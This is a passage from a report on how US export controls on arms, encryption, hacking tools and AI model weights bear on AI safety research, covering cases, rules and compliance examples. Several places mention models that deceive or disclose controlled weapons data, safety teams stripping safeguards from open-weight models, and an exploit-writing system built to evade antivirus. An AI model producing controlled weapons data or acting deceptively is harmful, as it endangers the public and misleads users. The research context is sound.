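The case is much weaker evidence that professors risk prison for ordinary safety research. Roth had signed a contract that contained the restrictions, and both his business partner and the university's export officer had warned him. The appeal was not decided on the exemption for fundamental research. An honest mistake can still lead to civil penalties, because civil liability for export violations is strict, according to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*.

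### What has changed since 2024

The biggest change for work with allies is an exemption for Australia and the United Kingdom, America's partners in the AUKUS security pact. Harris (2024) reported in *When will AUKUS allies receive US export control exemptions?* that the State Department still had not certified in April 2024 that the two countries qualified. The department certified them that August, and the exemption took effect on 1 September.

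American organisations registered with the department no longer need a licence to share many defence articles, technical data and defence services with approved "authorised users" in the two countries. The department keeps a list of technologies excluded from the exemption. A British defence contractor can benefit if it enrols. The exemption doesn't cover a London safety institute that hasn't enrolled, or an Australian citizen at an American lab on the basis of nationality alone.

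The State Department revised the Munitions List with effect from 15 September 2025. Its *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025) explains that an item belongs on the list if it gives a critical military or intelligence advantage or, for weapons, has an inherently military function. The department removed some equipment that protects satellite navigation from jamming and added the F-47 fighter to the aircraft whose specially designed parts are controlled.

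Officials also listed uncrewed underwater vehicles over 3,000 pounds that can operate without human interaction for more than 24 hours or 70 nautical miles. Several commenters objected that oceanographers and oil companies use such vehicles. Officials kept the entry because a buyer could easily turn a large one into a weapon, but they added an exemption for certain scientific and commercial work. By the same reasoning, they could list an AI model despite its civil uses if they thought it gave a critical military advantage.

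The wording of the entry for intelligence software is temporary. Officials decided that exporters might read a 2014 revision of Category XI as excluding certain intelligence analytics software, so they changed the text while they worked on a permanent fix. The latest extension ends on 30 August 2026, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Temporary Export Control Change for Military Electronics Extended*. Developers of such software should check the current text.

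By late 2025, Just Security had noted that neither the State Department nor BIS had issued authoritative guidance on how export controls apply to what AI models write. In March 2026, Friling Law was still relying on the general definitions and told clients only that model weights "may be" controlled.

### Models that may contain controlled data

The regulations leave open whether a model trained on controlled technical data is itself controlled. If a contractor trains a model on missile test data to steer the missile, the model is controlled almost regardless of its training data, because it is software directly related to a defence article. It is harder to tell whether a general-purpose model is controlled when its training data included a few controlled manuals among billions of other pages.

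The argument for controlling weights is that they can store passages from the training text, which a foreigner with a copy might be able to extract, as from a hard drive. The argument against is that the definition covers information required to build or operate a defence article, and a file from which nobody can recover such information doesn't obviously convey any. Friling Law says weights may be controlled if they reflect the characteristics or operational capabilities of a controlled system, which is a sensible reading but only one law firm's opinion.

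A lab could try to extract the manuals from its model, though failing to find them would not prove they aren't there. It can also ask the State Department for a commodity jurisdiction determination, a formal ruling on whether an item comes under the ITAR. Until it has one, the cautious course is to limit access to the weights to US persons, or to retrain the model without the controlled documents.

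A model may also produce technical data without having been trained on any, by combining facts from public sources. The Law Reform Institute tested this with an expert who used to analyse such questions for the State Department. They asked public models from four American developers plain questions about several categories of weapon, without trying to get around the safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as technical data in at least one category. The testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were right, and they chose not to publish the categories, so the test is only a proof of concept.

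The result still matters to people who test models for dangerous knowledge. If a model gives an evaluator a working design for a listed weapon, showing the transcript to a foreign colleague could be an export, unless the answer only repeats public-domain material. Checking whether it does can take an expert hours.

### Testing a targeting model with a mixed team

Suppose an American university is testing how reliably a model finds missile launchers in pictures from an armed drone. The model's output goes to the drone's fire control system. The Defense Department pays for the study under a contract that limits who may see the results. The material is unclassified. An American professor leads a German postdoc employed full time, a doctoral student from India, and a Canadian engineer who used to be a Chinese citizen. A partner company in London is an authorised user under the AUKUS exemption.

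The weights, the source code and the drone's own test images are probably all technical data. The German postdoc may see them under the exemption for university employees if she lives permanently in the United States, has the written notice and isn't barred by the contract. That exemption covers disclosure but not technical assistance, so the university should get approval before the professor trains her to test or modify the model. The Indian student and the engineer both need licences, and the engineer is unlikely to get one because of his former citizenship. The university can send the material to London without a licence if it is registered with the State Department and the model isn't on the list of excluded technologies. Describing the model's weak points to the student over lunch requires the same licence as emailing her the file.

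The whole team can still develop the test method together. Using published aerial photographs and an open-weight image classifier not built for a weapon, they could measure how accuracy falls in fog or at odd angles, and whether the classifier is right as often as its confidence scores imply. This is general engineering of the kind universities teach. The team should record from the start that its test code is meant for civil classifiers too, so that it does not become another Force Stand. Only members with permission would then run the code on the targeting model, and they should not coach the others on adapting it.

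The team can publish the method, the general-purpose code and the results for the open-weight classifier. It should hold back the conditions under which the targeting model fails. That information would help an enemy hide a launcher, and it is probably technical data because it would help someone modify the weapon's software. The contract limits access, so the university can't treat these results as fundamental research. It can ask the Defense Department to clear them for public release, and once the department approves unlimited distribution, no licence is needed to share them, even with readers in China or Iran. If the department refuses, readers won't learn how reliable the weapon is.

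## Controls on code before model weights: encryption, hacking tools and the first AI rule, 1991–2024

Publishing software normally takes it outside the EAR, but in the 1990s encryption was an exception. The government treated posting an encryption program on a website as an export, and two academics sued. Their lawsuits are the main reason American lawyers think the Constitution may limit controls on AI models. A later dispute over hacking tools ended with written exemptions for people who report security flaws. By the end of 2024, the Commerce Department had controlled one narrow kind of AI software and had decided against restricting open-weight models.

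### Encryption as a munition

In June 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email. Copies soon spread abroad. Strong encryption was then on the Munitions List, and federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for a possible arms export violation. They dropped the investigation in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book.

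Officials worried that foreign governments, terrorists and drug smugglers would use American encryption to hide their messages from American intelligence. The controls they wrote also covered academic work. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had devised an encryption method he called Snuffle. He described it in a mathematical paper and in two programs, and later wrote instructions in English for programming a computer to use it. When he asked the State Department whether he could publish these, it told him he needed a licence for all of them. He sued in February 1995, and that June the department said it restricted only the programs and the instructions, not the paper, according to the Ninth Circuit's appeal ruling, *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999).

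In December 1996 President Clinton moved non-military encryption to the Commerce Department, but researchers still faced restrictions on sharing their code. The EAR's exclusions for published software and fundamental research, which freed most academic code, did not apply to encryption software. Putting an encryption program online counted as exporting it unless the author took steps to keep foreigners from downloading it. Exporting a program on a floppy disk required a licence, but exporting the same program printed in a book did not.

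Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, wanted to post short encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. The ACLU of Ohio, whose lawyers argued his case, reports in its summary *Junger v. Daley* that he also worried that he might not be allowed to admit foreign students to the class. He sued in 1996 and, while the case was pending, asked the Commerce Department in June 1997 to classify his material. Officials replied that four of his five programs were on the control list as 5D002. They let him export the first chapter of his textbook in print but said an electronic copy containing the listed code would need a licence, which he never applied for.

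The evidence of harm to other researchers is mostly anecdotal, and nobody counted the papers or programs they withheld. Bernstein gave the court statements from several people, including one whom officials had found in violation of the rules for posting an encryption program. Junger told the same court that he had censored his own work for fear of breaking the rules.

### What the courts decided about source code

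Both men relied on the First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech. They argued that the licence requirement was a "prior restraint", a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. American courts are more suspicious of such rules than of punishing speech afterwards, because an official can silence someone without having to prove that the speech would do harm.

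In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for Bernstein by two to one. The majority held that source code can be speech because programmers write it for each other to read as well as for machines to run. It found three faults in the licensing system. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which gave them almost unlimited discretion. They had 90 days to decide or refer an application to the president, but no deadline applied after a referral. The applicant could not ask a court to review the final decision.

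The judges said the government could not have defended the rules as harmless because they restricted only foreign audiences, an argument it had not made. Bernstein's own right to speak was at stake, and the definition of export also covered conversations with foreigners inside the United States. This reasoning would matter to a lab with foreign staff, because it implies that deemed-export rules for source code may restrict the speech of the American who shares it.

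The ruling, the best-known American decision on code as speech, lasted less than five months and is not binding on any court. On 30 September the Ninth Circuit's order in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) withdrew the panel's opinion and granted a rehearing by the full court. The government then changed the regulations, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back without deciding it. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome. In July 2003 the trial judge ruled that he had no standing to challenge them, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's history of the case, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

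Junger's victory is less famous but still stands. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code. Judge Boyce Martin, who upheld Roth's conviction in the drone case eleven years later, wrote the opinion. He compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The AAUP, an association of university professors, had argued in a brief that code is most clearly protected when scholars share it for research.

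Martin did not strike down the encryption controls. He wrote that because code also makes machines do things, courts should apply "intermediate scrutiny", which requires the government to show that the harm is real and that the rule will directly reduce it. National security can outweigh the right to speak, but the record did not settle whether it did in this case, and Martin sent the case back for the trial court to consider the amended regulations.

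Those amendments, made in January 2000, let people post publicly available encryption source code without prior review if they told the government where to find it. This was a large change for academic cryptographers, who had needed a licence to put a program online and then only had to send an email. The lawsuits were probably not the only reason for the change, because software companies had lobbied for years to sell strong encryption abroad. In 2021 BIS dropped even the notice requirement for most such code.

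### Whether model weights are speech

If source code is speech, the government might also need a strong reason to stop someone from sharing model weights. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are not comparable to source code. Programmers write source code partly to explain ideas to one another. Weights are billions of numbers that even an expert cannot understand by reading, and people mainly use them to make a computer produce answers. In this respect they are closer to object code, which the Ninth Circuit panel deliberately left out of its ruling.

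Rozenshtein argues that even if sharing the weights is the best way to explain a model, that does not make them speech. He borrows an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, who had criticised the Junger decision. The best way to explain a new padlock is to hand it to someone, but that does not make padlocks speech. If it did, the First Amendment would cover nearly every object and action.

Safety research is an awkward case for this argument. A team may train a small model to deceive its users, then send the weights to colleagues so they can study how the deception works. The weights are then part of how scientists communicate, much as a biologist might send a sample with a paper. Kerr's padlock is still a fair reply, since the team could explain its method in prose and source code, but the colleagues could not check the finding as well without the model. Rozenshtein accepts that weights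 may deserve protection in some situations, such as when someone distributes them to protest AI regulation, though he thinks the government could still win such a case.

Paradis (2024) makes the best opposing argument in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. He treats the algorithms that run a language model as instructions, which courts let governments regulate fairly freely, and the model's weights as data that represent a huge collection of human writing selected by people. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about social media, the Supreme Court said that compiling other people's speech can itself be protected expression, even when the compiler uses algorithms. Paradis thinks the same should hold for a developer who selects and weights training text.

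Paradis also rejects the objection that nobody can read weights. Nobody can read the etched surface of a CD either, he argues, yet the music on it is protected. He takes it as evidence that weights carry a point of view that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC. He argues that laws aimed at language models should face "strict scrutiny", which requires the government to show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. He does not extend this to every kind of AI. A protein-folding model would get only whatever protection scientific data get.

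Paradis's argument is strongest against a law that dictates what a model may express, such as China's requirement that AI systems follow "socialist core values". It is weaker against an export control meant to stop foreigners from using a model to break into computers. Also, a language model produces text that nobody has written before, whereas a CD player plays back the song on the disc. Rozenshtein's account seems closer to how people use weights, but it depends on a judgement about their main purpose, and a court could reasonably disagree.

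Lawyers disagree about which part of a model has the stronger claim to First Amendment protection. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, almost the reverse of Paradis's view. In the Lawfare essay *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Rozenshtein and two other law professors, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, called the First Amendment criticism of a proposed California law "quite weak". They pointed out that no human writes a model's weights.

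Whether model weights are speech was still an open question in October 2026, when Vagle (2026) argued in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections either way. The Ninth Circuit panel's complaints suggest some possible protections. A licensing system would be easier to defend if officials had to apply a definite standard and meet a firm deadline, and if a court could review a refusal. Mark and Scher likewise expect courts to accept a licensing system for model releases if its procedures are adequate.

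Today's export licensing falls short on at least one of these points. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most BIS decisions from the statute people ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies in court. A lab could still bring a constitutional claim, but it would probably have to argue that BIS had violated its right to free speech, because it would be hard to get a judge to hear a complaint that BIS had simply acted unreasonably.

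The government would find it much harder to justify restricting papers. Mark and Scher think a scheme for classifying AI research would be a prior restraint of the most suspect kind. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A safety lab therefore probably has a much better claim to publish a written account of a dangerous flaw than to publish the model itself.

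### Hacking tools and security research

The next dispute began in 2013, when members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries including the United States that coordinates export controls, agreed to control products connected with "intrusion software". They wanted to stop companies from selling surveillance tools to repressive governments. Each member then had to write the controls into its own law.

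Under the definition, intrusion software must be specially designed to escape detection by a computer's monitoring tools or to defeat its protections. It must also either extract or change data, or alter the normal running of a program so that the program carries out someone else's instructions. The controls cover the systems and programs that generate, operate or deliver intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. The software an operator uses to install and direct spyware on a victim's phone is therefore controlled, but the spyware on the phone is not.

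Security researchers objected because the second half of the definition describes an ordinary exploit, a piece of code that uses a flaw to take over a program. They write exploits to prove that a flaw is real, then explain them to the company that has to fix the flaw. Such an explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software, so a researcher might need a licence to warn a foreign company that its product was unsafe.

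BIS made these fears worse in May 2015, when it proposed requiring a licence to export the listed items to any country except Canada. It also planned to refuse most applications for products that had or supported "zero-day" exploits, which attack flaws the software's maker doesn't know about. Google told BIS that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, because its engineers discussed security flaws across borders every day in emails, bug reports and meetings. Under the deemed-export rule, the same problem would arise between two engineers in one office.

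BIS never brought that proposal into force, but other countries, including Japan, had already adopted the Wassenaar controls. At the Pwn2Own contest, researchers win prizes for breaking into phones, browsers and other products with previously unknown exploits. The sponsor buys the exploits and passes the details to the manufacturers so that they can fix the flaws. In September 2015 the sponsor, Hewlett-Packard, pulled out of the mobile contest planned for Tokyo that November, blaming the difficulty of getting import and export licences in real time in Wassenaar countries.

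The cancellation shows how a control aimed at spyware dealers could stop work that makes phones safer. It doesn't show that Japanese law made the contest impossible, because the mobile contest returned to Tokyo in October 2016 under a new sponsor, Trend Micro, before Wassenaar members had agreed on exemptions. Trend Micro took a legal risk that the previous sponsor, a large company with cautious lawyers, had decided was not worth taking.

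The United States reopened negotiations with the other members, and in December 2017 they exempted two activities from the controls on technology. "Vulnerability disclosure" means finding a flaw, reporting it to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them. "Cyber incident response" means exchanging the information needed to deal with an attack. Both exemptions depend on who receives the information and why. A researcher can send a full explanation of an exploit to the affected company, but the exemption does not cover sending it to a stranger who is just curious.

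BIS adopted the controls in an October 2021 rule that took effect in March 2022. Controlled programs went on the list as 4D004, and technology for developing intrusion software as part of 4E001. BIS also created a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, or ACE, which lets most of these items go to most countries without an application. The exception does not cover:

- embargoed countries such as Iran and Cuba;
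- most exports to government users in a longer list of countries that includes China and Russia;
- private users located in China, Russia and certain other countries, apart from some favoured businesses such as banks, and apart from vulnerability disclosure and incident response;
- anyone who the exporter knows, or has reason to know, will use the item on a computer system without the owner's permission.

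The limit on private users does not apply to deemed exports, so an American lab can usually show listed hacking tools to a Chinese employee in its own office. Sending the same tools to a private company in Shanghai would normally need a licence. BIS had dropped the blanket approach of 2015 and instead separated likely defenders from likely attackers, as researchers had asked. The resulting rule is complicated, and a small team may struggle to apply it without a lawyer.

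### Code that tests whether a model can hack

These controls can cover some of the code that AI safety researchers use today, but they don't cover most of it. To test whether a model can hack, an evaluator typically gives it a program with a known flaw and a set of ordinary tools, then checks whether it can break in. The controls don't cover the flawed program, the scoring code, or a general framework that lets a model type commands and read the results, because these are not intrusion software and were not specially designed to generate or deliver it.

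An evaluator might instead build a system that prompts a model to write exploits, tests them against antivirus software, rewrites any that are detected, and installs the successful ones on a target machine. That system comes close to the description in 4D004, even if the evaluator runs it only on the lab's own computers. The purpose of the test does not change the classification. A general-purpose model inside the system would not become a listed item merely because it can write an exploit. A model fine-tuned only to write exploits is harder to classify, because BIS has no settled category for weights.

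The records of a test may be more sensitive than the code. If a model works out a new exploit and explains each step, the transcript could contain technology for developing intrusion software. The evaluator can send it to the maker of the vulnerable software under the exemption for vulnerability disclosure. Sending it to another AI lab to compare how well two models hack probably doesn't qualify, because the second lab isn't going to fix the flaw. ACE would normally cover the transfer if that lab is a private company in London, but the evaluator would probably need a licence if it is a Chinese state laboratory.

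Publishing a hacking test avoids these controls, but a team may have good reasons to keep it private. A published test could help attackers, and a developer could train its next model on the answers, which would make the score meaningless. A team that withholds its test for either reason has to check the control list before sharing it abroad.

### The 2018 act and the first AI rule

Encryption and hacking tools were already familiar when governments tried to control them. To address new technologies earlier, Congress used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to require several agencies to keep identifying "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and not yet controlled. BIS must then set appropriate controls on them, including at least a licence requirement for exports to countries under a US embargo. This covers China, because the US arms embargo counts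 for this purpose. The same act later provided the authority for the June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

The officials who choose these technologies must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether a control would keep it from spreading. They must also invite public comment. In November 2018 BIS asked for comments on 14 broad fields that might contain emerging technologies. One was AI, including neural networks, computer vision and language processing. A control on all of that would have affected most AI researchers in the country, and BIS never adopted one. Cremean argues that agencies held back because many controls on AI software would be ineffective.

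BIS took a much smaller step in January 2020. It controlled software specially designed to train a neural network to analyse geospatial imagery, such as satellite photographs, and three-dimensional scans of terrain. The software had to have all of the following features:

- a graphical interface in which the user marks examples of an object, such as a type of vehicle;
- a way to even out differences in scale, colour and rotation between those examples;
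- training of the network to detect the object;
- use of the trained network to find the object in new images by matching its rotation pattern.

The rule was so narrow that a research team doing the same training from a command line, with no graphical interface, would fall outside it. Exporting a program that met the description required a licence for every country except Canada, and showing its unpublished source code to a foreign colleague could be a deemed export.

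BIS put the control in a temporary category, 0D521, where it lapses after a year unless BIS extends it or moves the item to a permanent entry. BIS extended it more than once, and Cremean still cited the rule in 2025 as an example of an existing control on AI software. Anyone who develops such a program should therefore check the current list in Supplement No. 5 to Part 774 of the EAR. Researchers who study language models have no reason to worry about it.

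The geospatial rule is also weak evidence on whether AI software controls work. BIS chose a tool with an obvious military use, defined it by very specific features, and did not control the general image-recognition methods that academics had already published. A foreign government could build its own version from those methods, so the rule could delay a buyer who wanted the finished American product but could hardly keep the underlying skill from spreading.

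### Why published weights stayed free

By 2023 companies such as Meta were publishing the weights of large language models for anyone in the world to download. That October President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of doing so. Rozenshtein notes that officials were also reportedly considering export controls on some AI systems. The Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla, which both favour an open internet, led a joint comment by academics and civil-society groups. The signatories warned that courts might find that export controls on publishing weights violate the First Amendment.

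In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on communications policy, reported several weaknesses in the idea of restricting the publication of model weights. A rule that covered only large models would miss some of the harm open models already do, because people make sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults with models far below the 10-billion-parameter threshold the agency was considering. The risks would also remain despite US restrictions if other countries that can build powerful models let their developers publish them. NTIA noted but did not settle the argument that the First Amendment protects the sharing of weights.

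NTIA recommended against restricting the open models of 2024. It wanted the government to collect evidence about open models, compare it against warning signs agreed in advance, and keep the option of restricting later models if the evidence justified it. NTIA did not conclude that publishing weights would always be safe or that the law barred the government from preventing it.

The existing regulations led to the same result without a new decision. The EAR don't cover published technology or software, so a developer who posts weights for everyone needs no licence, whether weights count as technology or software. To change that, BIS would have to write a special exception, as the government did for encryption in the 1990s. BIS chose to leave published models out of its January 2025 control on weights.

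Controls on open weights also face a practical obstacle. Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, and a licence requirement imposed afterwards cannot bring back the copies. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a LessWrong post, overstates the legal obstacle when it says that long-standing protections for code as speech create "genuine constitutional barriers". The Ninth Circuit withdrew the Bernstein opinion, and the Sixth Circuit's decision concerned source code. But the two obstacles reinforce each other. Since a control on open weights can work only before publication, the government would have to make developers ask permission first, and a court that regarded weights as speech would treat this as a prior restraint.

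The freedom applies only to the published version of a model. If a safety team fine-tunes an open-weight model to remove its safeguards and keeps the new weights private, those weights are probably subject to the EAR, though they would normally be unlisted.

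## The control on closed model weights, January 2025 to November 2026

The Commerce Control List had an entry for model weights for 22 months. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added it in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Most of the rule was about where American companies could send advanced chips. The Trump administration never enforced the entry and has since removed it. It is still the only general rule the United States has made about which weights are too sensitive to share, and officials writing another could reuse its definitions.

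### Why BIS wanted to control weights

BIS reasoned that a hostile government would need an advanced model's design, supporting code and weights to use it. The design and code are often public, or an expert can work them out. The weights are much harder to get, because a developer produces them by running thousands of advanced chips for several months. BIS had restricted sales of those chips to China since 2022. A control on weights would also keep hostile governments from obtaining a finished American model instead of training their own.

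BIS was stricter with weights than it usually is for two reasons. Someone who has the weights can more easily remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping to build a weapon. Weights are also easy to copy, so BIS thought that one leak could give a terrorist group permanent access to a model's full abilities.

BIS still let foreigners use American models through apps and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's software send questions to a model on the developer's servers. It also left open-weight models uncontrolled because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. Those benefits included the work of small, independent groups that study model safety.

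BIS supported its case with intelligence assessments and research on how a model's performance rises with the computing used to train it. It relied on the view of government experts that the next generation of models would make dangerous activities much easier, and cited no test of a model at the size it chose to control.

### Counting to 10²⁶

The entry, ECCN 4E091, covered the parameters of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) or more operations. "Parameters" meant any values the model learned in training, which include its weights. "Operations" meant the calculations in the first stage of training and in all later training, including fine-tuning, but not those used to collect and clean the training data.

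BIS chose this number because models below it were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones. BIS thought controlling those models would achieve nothing.

A technical note to the entry shows the arithmetic for a simple model with one layer. Running one piece of training data forward through the model takes a multiplication and an addition for each parameter, or two operations. Working backwards to find out how to adjust the parameters takes another four. Each parameter therefore costs six operations for each piece of data:

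operations ≈ 6 × parameters × pieces of training data

For a language model, the pieces of training data are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 405 billion by 15.6 trillion gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, or 38 percent of the 10²⁶ threshold. To reach the threshold with a model of that size, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens.

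Some newer models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token. For those models, the formula should include only the parameters used on each token, because BIS was counting calculations rather than measuring file size.

Another technical note could have brought much smaller models under the control. It applied when more than ten percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data that a single other model had generated. The developer then had to add the operations spent on generating that data to the model's total. If the other model's weights were unpublished, the developer also had to add all the operations spent on training it.

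BIS presumably wanted to stop companies from passing a large model's abilities to a small one through distillation, a common method that trains the small model on the large one's answers. But safety researchers also train small models on the output of large ones. Suppose a lab builds a classifier to detect dangerous answers, and a fifth of its training uses unpublished text from a closed model above the threshold. Training the classifier might take 10²¹ operations, a hundred-thousandth of the limit. Under the note, the lab would have had to add the large model's training operations to that total, and the classifier's weights would have needed a licence to leave the country. The lab could have avoided this by publishing its training data, but few labs would want to publish a large collection of dangerous answers.

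### Published models and the rising floor

The entry did not cover models whose weights had been published, whatever their size. A developer would therefore have needed a licence to email a large model's unpublished weights to a colleague in Nairobi, but not to post the same weights publicly. BIS accepted this because it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and thought the best open-weight models were weaker than the best closed ones.

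The control also did not cover a private model built on a published one if the extra training stayed within 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, a limit that would rise if published models became strong enough. (BIS's introduction to the rule gives 2 × 10²⁵, but the figure in the entry itself had legal force.) Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on a billion tokens would take about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations, roughly a ten-thousandth of the limit. A safety team that removed the safeguards from an open-weight model and kept the result private would therefore have stayed far below the limit.

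BIS also saw no point in controlling a closed model weaker than one anybody could download, so it let the threshold rise as published models improved. Officials would take the most capable published model, as measured by a combination of widely used benchmarks, and estimate how many operations a developer would need to match it with the most efficient published methods. Closed models trained with fewer operations were exempt. If matching the best published model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, for example, the effective threshold would have tripled. The publisher's nationality made no difference, so a Chinese company could have loosened the American control by releasing a strong enough model.

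The floor still measured training computation, not ability. A wasteful developer might have used 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a closed model that was worse than the best free one, and the closed model's weights would have stayed on the list until the floor rose above that number.

To find out where the floor was, a developer could rely on guidance from BIS, or on technical opinions from the Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that tested models. It could also ask BIS to classify the model, but BIS was slow to answer such requests, and someone could easily have published a stronger model before the answer arrived.

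### Who could have received controlled weights

Every export of listed weights needed a licence, even to close allies. The chance of approval depended on where the recipient or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters. BIS named 18 partners: Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, Norway and ten members of the European Union (Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland). Officials would presume denial for recipients based anywhere else outside the United States. The National Law Review summarised the policy for partners as a presumption of approval, though BIS stated this only in its introduction and not in the regulation.

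The list left out the other 17 EU members, so a laboratory in Vienna or Warsaw faced the same presumption as one in Brazil. It also left out Singapore and Kenya, although both belonged to the international network of AI safety institutes that the United States had helped to start two months earlier. An American developer could have let either country's institute test a model remotely, as the network did in its joint exercises, but could not have expected permission to send it the weights.

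Recipients based in partner countries could avoid applying for a licence by using an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. They could even keep the weights in a third country, as long as it was not Macau or under a US arms embargo. The exception came with conditions on storage, which appear in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archive's plain-text copy of the amendments. From 15 January 2026, any building that held the weights would have had to meet requirements such as these:

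- an outside assessor certified every year that the data centre met strict American government security standards;
- the rooms holding the main servers had no windows, and the site had either guards patrolling day and night or an alarm system with a 15-minute response;
- the weights sat on machines that no other organisation used;
- nobody who had worked for the government or armed forces of China, or of another country under a US arms embargo, could enter unescorted.

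These are sensible precautions for a commercial data centre that holds a very valuable file, but a university research group would have struggled to meet them. A national supercomputing centre shared by several universities would have failed the condition on separate machines unless it set some aside.

Another condition would have particularly affected interpretability research. The operator had to limit how fast data could leave through any connection to the weights. If that limit would let someone extract the whole model within six months, users could access the model only through a narrow, well-defined interface, for purposes such as asking it questions or fine-tuning it.

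That limit is low for interpretability research. A model with 405 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills 810 gigabytes, which comes to about 51 kilobytes a second over six months. This research uses a model's internal readings, and in a model built like Llama 3.1 405B, a single layer produces 16,384 numbers for each token, or about 33 kilobytes. Sending out one layer's readings at two tokens a second would exceed the limit. Researchers could have analysed the readings inside the secure building and taken out only summaries, but they could not have worked in the usual way, with the model on one machine and large files of readings on another.

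The control also extended to models made abroad. Under a "foreign direct product" rule, the EAR can cover products made in other countries with American technology. BIS applied this rule to closed models above the threshold if the developer had trained them on advanced chips subject to the EAR, and it believed that nobody could train such a model without those chips. A company in Paris would have needed American permission to give its own model's weights to an institute in Nairobi. The control would still have applied if the company had fine-tuned the model on chips the United States didn't control.

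### The four acts of sharing under the rule

The American safety lab in the earlier example has a doctoral student from India, a partner institute in Germany, an evaluator in London and a paper to publish. This time, a developer has lent the lab the weights of a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The example is set in spring 2026 and assumes that BIS is enforcing the rule as written.

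Giving the student access to the weights would be a deemed export to India, since the entry classed weights as technology. The lab would need a licence unless an exemption for employees applied to her. If she only sent the model questions through an interface, without access to the file, the lab would not be releasing the weights to her and would not need a licence.

The German institute can receive the weights without an application, provided its computers meet the storage conditions. If the institute doesn't control a suitable building, the lab has to apply for a licence and has a good chance of getting one. Forwarding the weights to a Brazilian university would require a separate licence, which BIS would probably refuse. The lab can send the training code to Germany or Brazil as freely as before, because the entry covers only learned values.

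The evaluator in London can test the model remotely without a licence. The paper is also unaffected, because the entry covered weights and not findings about them.

The control would have affected two of the four acts, and the lab could still have lawfully completed one of those with a sufficiently secure partner. But BIS observed that developers kept their most advanced closed weights to themselves, so most researchers who wanted to study such a model would not have had access to its weights even without the control.

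### Which colleagues counted as employees

BIS exempted some deemed exports of model weights, but this exemption was narrower than the one it had made for chip technology in 2022. It covered only "permanent regular employees" of organisations based in the United States or a partner country. It applied regardless of nationality, so a Chinese citizen with a long-term job at an American AI company could work on the weights without a licence. An Iranian employee would probably still have needed one, because the exemption did not lift the entry's separate anti-terrorism control.

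For the meaning of the phrase, BIS pointed to BIS's *§ 734.20 Activities that are not deemed reexports*, a section that it had written for foreign companies with staff from third countries. There are two ways to qualify. The organisation can employ the person permanently, which means for at least a year. Or the person can be a contract worker who meets all of these conditions:

- a long-term contract, with the work done at the organisation's premises or wherever it assigns;
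- the organisation sets the schedule and duties;
- the work is full-time and for no one else;
- the person signs a confidentiality undertaking.

The definition suits an engineer at a technology company. Applied to the people who pass through a research laboratory, it gives uneven results:

| Person at the American lab | Exempt? |
|---|---|
| Doctoral student with a 12-month contract as a research assistant | Probably |
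| Doctoral student on a scholarship, with no job at the university | No |
| Visiting scholar with a permanent post at Oxford | Yes, on a literal reading |
| Visiting scholar with a permanent post at the University of Nairobi | No |
| Fellow on a three-month stipend | No |

Whether a doctoral student qualified would have depended on how the university paid her. A student with a one-year employment contract appears to qualify, even if she works part-time, because only contract workers have to be full-time. Many universities instead appoint research assistants for a nine-month academic year and then renew the appointment. A lawyer could argue that a student with several renewals is permanent in practice, but the definition requires "not less than a year", and a cautious compliance office would probably have said no.

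The exemption covered permanent employees of any organisation based in the United States or a partner country, even if they did not work for the lab sharing the weights. Two visiting scholars of the same nationality in the same American lab would therefore have had different rights if one was a permanent employee of Oxford, which qualified, and the other of the University of Nairobi, which did not. BIS may not have intended this, and a lab would have been wise to ask before relying on it.

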